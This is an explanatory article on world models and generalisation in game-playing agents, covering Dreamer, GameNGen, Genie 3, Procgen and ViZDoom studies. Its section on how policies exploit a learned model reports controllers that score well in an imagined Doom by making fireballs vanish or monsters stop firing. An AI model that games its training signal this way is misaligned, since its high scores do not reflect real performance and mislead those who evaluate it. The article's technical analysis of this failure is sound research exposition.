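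A memory state that keeps everything relevant restores the Markov property that a single Doom frame lacks. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured the benefit of memory in a top-down racing game. A linear controller given only the code of the current frame averaged 632 points. With the memory state added, it averaged 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. A more complex controller without the memory state reached 788, so extra computation alone did not match the gain from memory. In this experiment the controller still trained in the real game.

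### Dodging fireballs in a learned copy of Doom

In their second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model. They used Take Cover, a ViZDoom scenario in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room and the agent can step left, step right or stay put. The return is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (one minute). An agent solves the task if its return averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive episodes.

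The training data came from 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. A random agent survives for about 210 steps, so the recordings contained roughly two million steps, or 17 hours of play. An encoder learned to compress each frame from 12,288 values to a code of 64 values. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. It predicted the code as a mixture of five bell curves, which let it represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster throwing a fireball or not.

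The controller was a linear policy, like the rule that balances Cart Pole. It had 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers in the code and the 1,024 in the network's memory. An evolution strategy tested 64 sets of weights at a time, each in 16 imagined episodes, and used the survival times to choose the next sets.

The best controller averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, compared with 820 for the leader on OpenAI's leaderboard. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), confirms that the real game was used only to collect random play and never to train the controller.

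The model was far from perfect and could not keep track of how many monsters there were. But it had learned that stepping left moves the view, that walls stop the agent, and that several fireballs can be in the air at once, each on its own course. Those rules were enough for the agent to learn to dodge the fireballs.

### How the policy exploited the model

In early experiments, the controller found two ways to avoid fireballs that worked in the imagined game but not in the real one. In some episodes, it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move so that the fireball vanished.

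A simple equation shows why this tends to happen. The return that a policy earns in the model is its return in the game plus an error:

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) = J_{\text{game}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Searching for the highest $J_{\text{model}}$ favours policies that play well, but also policies with a large positive error. A harder search is more likely to find a policy of the second kind. The controller also received the network's whole memory state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory, which makes errors easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an example of optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

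They addressed this by making the model less predictable, using a setting called temperature that controls how randomly it draws the next code. The model nearly always draws the most likely outcome at a low temperature, but raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common and fireballs fly more erratically. The table gives the average survival time and standard deviation for controllers trained at different temperatures.

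| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the real game. This failure differs from the vanishing fireballs because here the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, probably because not firing is the most likely outcome at any moment. Almost any policy would have earned a perfect score, so the controller could score well without learning to dodge.

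At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game. The agent sometimes died in the model for no visible reason, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the controller played more cautiously and its scores varied less between episodes, but its average only just passed the threshold.

The lead of temperature 1.15 over 1.00 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from lucky test episodes. But the table has only one score per temperature, and the scores might change if Ha and Schmidhuber trained new controllers. They also needed scores from the real game to identify the best temperature. Without those scores, they would have had to guess, and the temperature that scored highest in the model, 0.10, scored lowest in the real game.

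### Looking for diamonds in Minecraft

Random play was enough for Take Cover because a random agent sees nearly everything the scenario contains. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder games to need repeated rounds, in which a better policy reaches new places and the model learns from them. DreamerV3 works this way, storing new experience as it plays and training the model and the policy at the same time.

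Its best-known test is finding a diamond in Minecraft, with a new, randomly generated world for every episode. The agent has to obtain 12 items in order, from a log through a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe to the diamond, and earns 1 point for each. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get the diamond.

DreamerV3 predicts only 15 steps ahead, or three quarters of a second in Minecraft, which is too short to plan a route to a diamond. A separate network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow those steps, and the policy learns to reach states with high estimated returns. The world model therefore only has to be accurate over short stretches. When the agent plays, it follows its policy without looking ahead.

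DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Three other algorithms, including PPO, never found any. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Finding at least one diamond per run is a weak test because a run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,700 episodes. An agent that succeeded in only 0.2% of them would still find a diamond in nearly every run.

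The researchers had also made the game easier. The later *Nature* version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), explains that breaking a block normally means holding a button for hundreds of steps. The probability that an untrained agent choosing among 25 actions would hold the right one for 400 steps is less than $10^{-559}$. The researchers therefore made blocks break within a few steps. The agent could also craft an item with a single action, and it received its health and inventory counts as numbers.

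On DMLab, a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks, DreamerV3 trained on 100 million frames outscored two model-free agents trained on a billion. Those agents were not designed to learn from little data, so the tenfold difference overstates the advantage of having a model. The result still suggests that learning the dynamics can help in 3D worlds, as it did on the small control tasks.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings alone

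Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned from recorded human play and did not interact with the game during training. The recordings cover 2,541 hours, about 183 million frames, and include the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Learning without interaction matters for robots, because a half-trained robot that explores on its own can do damage.

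In training, the world model first learned to predict the recordings. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a log. Finally, the agent practised inside the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. The penalty probably also makes the agent less likely to exploit the model's errors, because it keeps the policy near situations that the recordings cover.

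Two further precautions were meant to keep the world model from predicting success too often. Half of the policy's training data showed players completing one of the tasks. The world model learned only from the other half, a uniform sample of the recordings, because including the successful half would have made its predictions too optimistic. The designers also prevented the model from using the name of the current task in its predictions, since it might otherwise have predicted a diamond because the agent was looking for one.

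Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real Minecraft game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent based on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, learned to imitate the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which learned by imitating 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

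The most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after it practised in its world model. Both versions had the same world model and recordings, but the practised version succeeded more often and reached each item sooner, with a larger advantage on harder items. The model must therefore have captured some of the rules that matter for playing.

Dreamer 4's 0.7% can't be compared with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode but played with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and normal block-breaking. The 0.7% is also based on only seven diamonds, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 1.4%. A fixed sequence of prompts set the agent's next goal, so it did not have to work out the order of the steps.

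The Gemini agents that defeated Minecraft's final dragon in 2026 got much further, but they did not learn a model from pixels. *Solaris* (2026) extends learned models to several players at once with a video world model for Minecraft. Such a model must also keep the players' views consistent, so that two players looking at a wall see the same one.

### Doom without the game engine

Other researchers have built learned simulators mainly for people to play in. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) presented one called GameNGen in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*. It is a neural network that generates Doom frame by frame in response to a player's key presses. They first trained an agent with PPO in ViZDoom and recorded its play from its first random actions onwards. They then retrained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image network, on 70 million examples from these recordings to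 predict the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions.

GameNGen runs at 20 frames per second on one specialised chip. It tracks health and ammunition, and the player can open doors and damage enemies. Its errors would normally build up, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. In an early version, the picture deteriorated within 20 to 30 frames even when the player stood still. Adding noise to the earlier frames during training fixed this, because the network learned to correct flawed input.

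Ten people watched short clips of GameNGen next to clips of the real game and tried to pick out the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of continuous play, they were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulator's weaknesses, could often tell which was real within a few seconds.

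These ratings are good evidence that the frames look right, but they can't show whether the game's rules hold over longer periods. GameNGen's memory covers 3.2 seconds, and no clip was longer than that. A viewer who sees only the last three seconds can't tell that a monster has come back to life if the player killed it ten seconds earlier.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, creates a new interactive world from a text description instead of copying one game. According to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, these worlds run at 720p and 24 frames per second and stay consistent for several minutes. The news site The Decoder reports in *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* that the model generates each frame based on up to a minute of what came before.

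| Simulator | World | Frames per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | Doom | 20 | 3.2 seconds |
| Oasis (large version) | Minecraft | About 5 | 1.6 seconds |
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft | 21 | 9.6 seconds |
| Genie 3 | Any, from text | 24 | Up to a minute |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the simulators ran on different hardware. Hafner and colleagues estimated the speed of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator, for a single graphics processor. Genie 3 can keep a world consistent for minutes, but they point out that it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. This makes it poorly suited to learning crafting, and they could not test it on Minecraft tasks.

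### Convincing frames and correct rules

A model that learns by reconstructing frames is trained to get most of the pixels right, but only a few pixels may matter for control. Suppose a distant fireball covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels in a small frame. A model that leaves it out still gets 99.8% of the picture right, but an agent that trains in this model will not learn to dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber saw a similar problem in their encoder. It reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of the Doom room, which has no effect on play, but lost the road tiles in the racing game, which earn the points.

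A model can also predict frames well with almost no memory, because most of the next frame is already visible in the last two. Valevski and colleagues trained versions of GameNGen with different amounts of history and measured how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones. Going from one frame of history to two improved the match from 20.9 to 22.0 decibels, but going from two frames to 64 raised it only to 22.4. An agent in a maze, however, may depend on things that the frames seldom show.

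GameNGen fills such gaps with guesses based on how its training agent behaved. If a player keeps shooting, the simulator may create an enemy, because the agent usually fired when enemies were present. The frames look plausible, but cause and effect are reversed. An agent rewarded for kills could exploit this by firing into an empty room until enemies appeared, and in the real game it would keep shooting at walls. Valevski and colleagues did not train an agent inside GameNGen, so nobody has tested this.

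A person can check a simulator's rules by trying to accomplish something in it. Hafner and colleagues gave a player 16 tasks inside several Minecraft models, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the large version of Oasis. In Oasis, placing a few blocks often made a large structure appear that the player had not built. In Dreamer 4's model, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and Hafner and colleagues describe the model as far from a full copy of the game.

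Predicting frames is still useful for control, even though it is not the same as recovering the rules. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while preventing parts of its training signal from shaping its codes and memory. Performance depended much more on the signal from reconstructing the input than on the signal from predicting rewards and values. Every frame gives the agent something to learn from, whereas a reward may appear only once in thousands of steps.

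### Practising in imagined levels

If a world model has learned from many levels of a game, an agent might be able to practise in new levels that the model generates. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imagined Autocurricula*, using seven of the 2D games in Procgen. They trained a world model on recordings of expert, average and random play, trained agents only inside that model, then tested the agents on real levels that were not in the recordings. They report that these agents generalised considerably better than agents trained with the best earlier methods.

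An imagined level in this system is a recorded starting frame and a number of steps to play. The model has to make up whatever lies beyond the frame. Half the time, the agent starts from a random frame with a random number of steps. Otherwise it returns to starting points where it did better than it had predicted, since it probably has more to learn from them. As the agent improves, it stops exceeding its predictions on the easy starting points and moves on to harder ones.

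This way of choosing levels may keep returning the agent to places where the model is wrong, because a reward that the model generates by mistake also makes the agent do better than expected. Güzel and colleagues reduce another form of exploitation by varying the length of the imagined episodes, so the agent can't rely on a fixed end point. *PROWL* (2026) applies a related idea to training the world model itself, using regret, the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return.

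### How much data it takes

The amounts of recorded experience differ enormously between the two kinds of benchmark.

| Method | Task | Recorded experience |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, 2022 | Cart Pole | 30 steps plus 2 episodes |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Take Cover | About 2 million steps |
| GameNGen | Doom levels | 70 million examples |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft, simplified controls | 100 million steps |
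| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft, ordinary controls | 183 million frames |

Training on Take Cover used about 70,000 times as many steps as the first 30 steps in Cart Pole, although both policies were simple and each agent had two or three actions to choose from. These figures are not minimum requirements. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how well their method works with 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000. SINDy also received the full state and a list of candidate terms, which the other methods did not.

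Much of the remaining difference comes from the number of separate rules. One equation describes the whole slope in Mountain Car, while Minecraft has more than 350 crafting recipes. An agent can't learn the recipe for an iron pickaxe by watching trees fall, so each rule has to appear in the recordings, preferably many times. If players do something once every ten hours, 2,541 hours of recordings contain about 250 examples.

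The recordings also have to show the places the model will reproduce. Valevski and colleagues compared GameNGen with a version trained on random play. The two were about equally accurate near the start of a level. GameNGen was clearly better at a medium distance, which the trained agent reached more often than the random one, but both did poorly far from the start.

The survey *World Models* (2026) calls learned models "data multipliers" because an agent can use them to generate any number of imagined steps from each real one. The agent can then play the real game less, but the imagined steps contain no information about a room or recipe that is missing from the recordings.

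That information may be easier to get from ordinary video. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. By two measures of image similarity, the model gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the actions. In another test, it received actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world, and video without actions from two others, a lava-filled underworld and a region of black towers. When it predicted the effects of actions in those two worlds, it gained 76% and 80% of the benefit by the same measures. Because these measures only compare how frames look, they do not show that an agent could have learned to play from so few recorded actions.

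More training data of any kind does not remove the problem of hidden state. A model that remembers 9.6 seconds can't recall what a player put in a chest a minute ago. A longer memory would help with the chest, but not with places the player has never visited. In Cart Pole, an agent that knows the dynamics and the present state can calculate everything that will happen, but in a newly generated Minecraft world, even an agent with a perfect model of the rules would have to dig to find out where the diamonds are.

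## Does skill in a 3D environment carry over to new levels?

Skill tends to carry over when the features that differ in the new levels already varied during training. Agents trained with many wall textures usually cope with unfamiliar ones, and in 2D games, agents trained on thousands of layouts cope with new layouts. An agent trained on a single map may lose much of its skill on other maps, even if the training map was very detailed.

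### How an agent memorises a map

An agent can memorize a Doom map that never changes, even one with dozens of rooms. Suppose the exit is always to the left of a brown wall. An agent that learns to turn left at brown walls earns as much reward as one that learns to look for doors, and turning left is probably easier to learn. Its weights then store the layout, so it doesn't need to explore or remember anything during an episode. Randomizing the monsters and starting points varies the agent's experience but doesn't change the layout.

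Researchers detect memorisation by keeping some levels out of training. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Procgen, shows how misleading a score can be without this precaution. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. In most of the 16 games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. But tests with levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

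### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on new ones. Suppose solving a maze earns 1 point, and an agent solves 9 of its 10 training mazes and 12 of 20 new ones. The gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the agent can solve 60% of mazes without having trained on them, it would have solved about 6 of the training mazes anyway, and it has probably memorised the other 3.

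*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) measured the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones in CoinRun, a 2D game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. It also tested agents in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, so memory helps. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of training levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

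| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Gap | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | – | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.1 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 64,000 | – | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
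| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 98.8 | 99.4 | −0.5 |

After training on 100 levels of CoinRun, the agent solved two thirds of the new ones. That result is less impressive given that, in Procgen's slightly different version of CoinRun, a policy that can't see the screen still collects the coin about half the time.

The gap between training and test scores can also shrink because the agent does worse on the training levels. With a smaller network, the CoinRun gap fell from 32.7 points at 100 training levels to 1.7 at 16,000, but about a third of this drop came from lower training scores. The network could no longer memorise all the levels, and it had not learned to play well enough to make up for that.

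Agents needed far more training levels in RandomMazes than in CoinRun, and one possible reason is that RandomMazes requires memory. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because an agent trained on 6,400 levels of a harder version of CoinRun, which also requires memory, performed almost as well on new levels as on its training levels. But that agent trained for about eight times as many steps.

Across Procgen's games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they scored as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many games, adding levels eventually improved the training score too, whereas in ordinary machine learning a larger training set usually makes it worse. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues suggest that the easy levels teach skills that help with the hard ones.

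All these test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so a gap of zero doesn't guarantee success on levels from another source. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator made their training levels.

### Not knowing which level it is

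Limited training levels cause a less obvious problem, which Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Even if the agent can see everything in a new level, it may not know what it is looking at. Its training levels may fit two beliefs equally well, for example that green tiles are doors and that green tiles are walls. The correct belief then acts as a hidden part of the state, and a fully observed game becomes partially observed for this agent. Ghosh and colleagues call the result an epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden depends on the agent's knowledge. The best policy for new levels maximises

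$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c \mid D)}\left[J_c(\pi)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of training levels, $c$ is a possible version of the new level, and $P(c \mid D)$ is the probability of that version given what the agent has seen. $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return if that version is the true one.

One example is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess, and the game continues until it answers correctly. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the correct answer immediately, which requires neither memory nor randomness.

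An agent might judge that a new picture is a boot with probability 0.6 and a sandal with probability 0.4. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will be wrong 40% of the time and will then repeat the same wrong answer forever. If it remembers its guesses, it will try "sandal" when "boot" is wrong, so it makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. If it has no memory, its best strategy is to choose at random, as at the junction in Doom, but even with the best probabilities it makes about 0.98 wrong guesses on average.

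If Ghosh and colleagues are right, some randomness should help on new levels even when it is useless on the training levels. The CoinRun results are consistent with this. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues made training more random in two ways, by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones and by rewarding less predictable policies. Both improved scores on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the image. But random actions also take the agent to places it would otherwise miss, so the experiment doesn't show that Ghosh and colleagues' explanation is right.

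### Does a first-person view help?

CoinRun and Procgen are 2D, so their results may not apply to first-person worlds. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalization in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2020) compared similar agents in a simulated 3D room and a 2D grid. The agents learned to follow instructions such as finding or lifting a named object. The test combined familiar words in new ways, such as asking an agent to lift something it had only been asked to find. The agents did better on new combinations in the 3D room than in the 2D grid.

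That comparison changes many things at once, including the images and the available movements. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared two views of the 2D world, one fixed and one centred on the agent. The agent generalised better with the centred view, so point of view matters even without a third dimension, and the 3D room's advantage can't be attributed simply to its being 3D. A first-person view also shows each object from many angles and distances, which gives the network more varied examples to learn from.

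The study tested agents on new instructions in a familiar kind of room, so it doesn't show that agents navigate new 3D levels more easily than new 2D ones.

### Failures of seeing

Agents fail most clearly in Doom when only the appearance changes. Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games*, used four versions of a ViZDoom room with a single stationary monster. The rules and layout were the same in all four: the original, one with a different monster, one in flat colours and one with animated walls. They trained one agent on each version and tested each agent on all four.

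Every agent learned to win in the version it trained on, but only one of the 12 tests in another version went well. In most of the others, the agent stood still or moved at random while firing continuously. A new monster was enough to confuse an agent even when the walls stayed the same. The task requires no exploration or long memory, so the agents must have failed because they could not recognise what was on the screen.

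Varying the textures during training seems to fix much of this. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that randomising textures in training improved generalisation in Arnold, the Doom competition bot. Serafim and colleagues describe an earlier ViZDoom agent that also trained on random textures and then played equally well with new ones on the same map.

Tomilin, Dai and colleagues (2022) built *LevDoom*, a larger test made from four ViZDoom scenarios, each with five levels of difficulty. They report that popular algorithms failed in the modified environments. The LevDoom project page describes the difficulty as based on visual modifications, but obstacles, faster enemies and, in one scenario, a lava floor also change how the game plays. An agent that fails at a high level may not have recognised the enemies, or it may have recognised them but needed a different strategy.

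*KAGE-Bench* avoids this ambiguity by changing one visual feature at a time. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built it as a 2D platform game in which the physics and rewards stay fixed. Their reasoning is that appearance can affect an agent without memory only by changing which action it takes in each state. If $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ is the probability that state $s$ produces image $o$ under appearance $\xi$, the agent's behaviour in that state is

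$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

Only the game's appearance changes, so any loss of return must come from the agent's response to the new images. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents for 25 million steps, with ten runs for each of 34 pairs of appearances. The table gives the average success rates.

| What changed | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
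| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting objects or characters | 81% | 56% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% |

The third group, labelled "layout" in the benchmark, changes the colour from cyan to red but not the arrangement. The figures also overstate the agents' performance, because each is the best rate an agent reached at any point in training.

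A policy that ignores the screen and always runs right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time, more often than the trained agents did under five of the six kinds of change. But a run must cover 490 units to count as a success, and an ideal run covers only about 500. With the filters on, the agents still covered 88% of their usual distance. Many of them probably still knew how to play but were slowed by hesitation or obstacles.

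Training on varied backgrounds made agents much better at handling new ones too. Agents that trained on a black background lost 92% of their success rate on a purple one. Those that trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on purple, lime and indigo ones. Agents that trained with three photographs as backgrounds showed no drop in success rate on a fourth.

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the agent's network. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they recorded the features that the vision network computes from each image. When the appearance changed, the features mostly shifted along a few directions in which they had already varied during training. They then added noise along those directions in training, so that the policy learned to tolerate such shifts. In four of five Procgen games,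 this worked better on new levels than altering the training images. New Procgen levels differ in both layout and appearance, so the result doesn't show whether the method helps with layouts.

### Giving a Doom agent perfect labels

Another way to test how much perception matters is to give the agent an image that is already labelled. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, trained ViZDoom deathmatch agents on one map and tested them on two others, one open with constant fighting and the other hard to navigate. Some agents received the usual colour image, and others received a mask that labels every pixel as wall, enemy, medikit and so on. The game engine can supply a perfect mask, or a separate network can predict one from the image.

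| Agent's input | Training map | Open new map | Complex new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 15.2 | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Perfect mask | 15.2 | About 15 | 9.1 |
| Predicted mask | 15.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Last four perfect masks | 15.1 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Top built-in bot | 9.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 |

The scores are average frags per match. The colour-image agent scored higher on the open new map than on its training map because the open map offers every player more targets. Subtracting its new-map score from its training score would therefore give a negative gap. The score of the top built-in bot, which uses stored knowledge of each map, is a rough measure of difficulty. The agent outscored this bot by 55% on the training map, 27% on the open map and 13% on the complex one, so by this measure much of its advantage did not carry over to the new maps.

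Recognition errors in the predicted masks lowered performance, compared with perfect masks, by only 1% on the training map but by 14% on the complex map. The complex map contained structures absent from the predicting network's training data, such as a window that players can see through but not cross.

On the complex map, however, the agent with a single perfect mask beat the top bot by only 20%, while the agent with the last four masks beat it by 43%. Huang concludes that information about time helps with navigation. But the agent makes one decision every four frames, so four masks cover only about a third of a second. That could help an agent notice that it is stuck against a wall, but not remember which corridors it has searched.

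Agents that received both the colour image and the mask did best on the training map and the open map, averaging 19.3 and 21.5 frags. The mask therefore helps even on a familiar map. Huang tried several learning rates and chose the best agent for each type of input, so some of the smaller differences may be due to luck in training.

### Failures of memory

In a new maze, an agent has to find the goal by exploring, but it should find it faster the next time. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested for this in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D platform. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it reappeared elsewhere in the same maze and had to find the goal again, as often as it could in 1,200 steps. They measured

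$$\text{latency ratio} = \frac{\text{steps to find the goal the first time}}{\text{average steps to find it again}}$$

An agent that needs 300 steps to find the goal the first time and 100 on each return has a ratio of 3. A ratio of about 1 means finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again. The tested agent had a recurrent network, so in principle it could remember the way.

When Dhiman and colleagues trained and tested the agent in one maze, moving the goal between episodes, the ratio was generally above 1. When they trained it on up to 1,000 mazes and tested it on 100 new ones, they found no measurable sign that it used what it had seen earlier in the episode. Average reward rose as the number of training mazes grew from 10 to 100, but not beyond that. Judged by reward alone, the agent would have appeared to generalise successfully. They suggest that it had learned a good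 general way of exploring.

Seeing was not the problem. The agent had trained with random wall textures, and changing them made no significant difference to its results.

The paper's abstract describes the result as a failure to transfer map use to unseen mazes. But the agent trained on 1,000 mazes also had a ratio close to 1 when tested on ten of those mazes. It had not learned to use a map it built during the episode, so it had no such ability to transfer. In the single-maze experiment, the agent had to remember only the goal because the network's weights could store the layout, while with 1,000 mazes it had to remember both the layout and the goal.

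The RandomMazes results suggest that 1,000 mazes may also be too few. In that 2D game, agents solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes and 99% after training on 128,000. The capture-the-flag agents in Quake III, which trained on a new map in every game, also used memory and played well on maps they had never seen. Dhiman and colleagues' result is strong evidence about one algorithm and a limited set of mazes, but not about what 3D agents can learn in general.

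### Failures of planning

Planning is harder to test on its own, because an agent can't plan a route through a maze it doesn't remember. Dhiman and colleagues built two simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. The agent that had trained on 1,000 mazes took the shorter route 50% of the time in one and 43% in the other, no better than chance. Poor planning could explain this result, but so could a failure to remember the layout.

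Their single-maze experiments are more informative. When the goal never moved, the agent took nearly the shortest path. When the goal moved between episodes, the agent's return trips were faster than its first search but still longer than necessary, even when it always started from the same place. The agent had trained in that maze throughout and had already found the goal in that episode, so it may have been unable to use its knowledge of the maze and the goal's position together to plan a route. It may also have remembered the goal's position only roughly.

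Supplying a map removes most of the need for memory. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested an agent with a map in DeepMind Lab. The agent trained on 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 cells and was tested on 900 mazes of up to 21 by 21. In test mazes larger than any it had trained on, with up to about three times as much open space, it found more than 90% of the targets. It still had to match its first-person view to the map and follow a route. This suggests that these skills can carry over to new layouts after training on relatively few mazes, and that building the map is the harder part. But this agent and Dhiman's had different designs, so the map may not explain the whole difference in performance.

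Misreading an image can also lead an agent to plan badly. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent with a world model starts its predictions from its reading of the current image, so if an unfamiliar background distorts that reading, every predicted step builds on the mistake. They trained a planning agent, TD-MPC2, to predict the same future from clean and distorted images. Its average score under new visual conditions rose from 599 to 778 on six control tasks, including a cart-and-pole swing-up.

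The results give less support to the idea that planning makes agents more fragile overall. Without the extra training, TD-MPC2 scored 599, only slightly below the 626 of DrQ-v2, an agent that doesn't plan, and the two were almost equal on four robot tasks. None of these tasks requires navigating a new level, so the results don't show how much such errors matter in a maze.

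## Does skill carry over to 3D games the agent has not seen?

Some skill carries over. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that made hours of progress in commercial games missing from its training, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. But agents of this kind start from models already trained on huge amounts of text and images, so an agent that was shown no recordings of a game can still have learned about it from a written guide.

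The Doom agents of 2016 to 2020 started with random weights, so they would have had to be trained from scratch for a different game. A model pretrained on text about video games, however, can guess that the green vest in Deadly Corridor is armour, and can read menus and mission descriptions. It therefore makes sense to test such a model in a new game without training it there, although a good result may come partly from information about the game in its pretraining data.

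### Whole games from the raw screen

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) is a strict version of this test. Models that handle both text and images had to finish ten games from the 1990s, including the first-person shooter Doom II and several 2D games. Each model received the raw screen and a short description of the controls and objectives, but no rewards during play. It could keep written notes but could not use maps drawn over the screen, data from inside the game or hints from people. Three of the games are secret and run on a private server.

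The score is the share of each game that the model completes, averaged over the games. Zhang and colleagues took checkpoint images from walkthrough videos on YouTube and compared them automatically with the model's screen.

The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. In a three-game version that paused while the model was deciding, it completed 1.6%. In both versions, Gemini reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, which counts as 4.8% of that game, and reached no checkpoints in the other games. The second score is higher because the same 4.8% is averaged over three games instead of ten.

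Pausing did let two other models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, reach the same checkpoint. The scores of three of the five models did not change, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model did considerably better with the game paused. No model reached the first checkpoint of Doom II in either version.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In a Zelda game, the models noticed that the door was at the bottom of the room, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash spent all its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been and walked back and forth between the same areas, like the memoryless agent at the junction.

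In three simple practice games, the models showed a more basic weakness in controlling the mouse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could click on all ten targets, but no model dragged more than one of ten markers along a path. A person using the same interface completed all three games. A model that can't drag the mouse will do badly in many games however well it plans, so the whole-game scores are a poor measure of planning.

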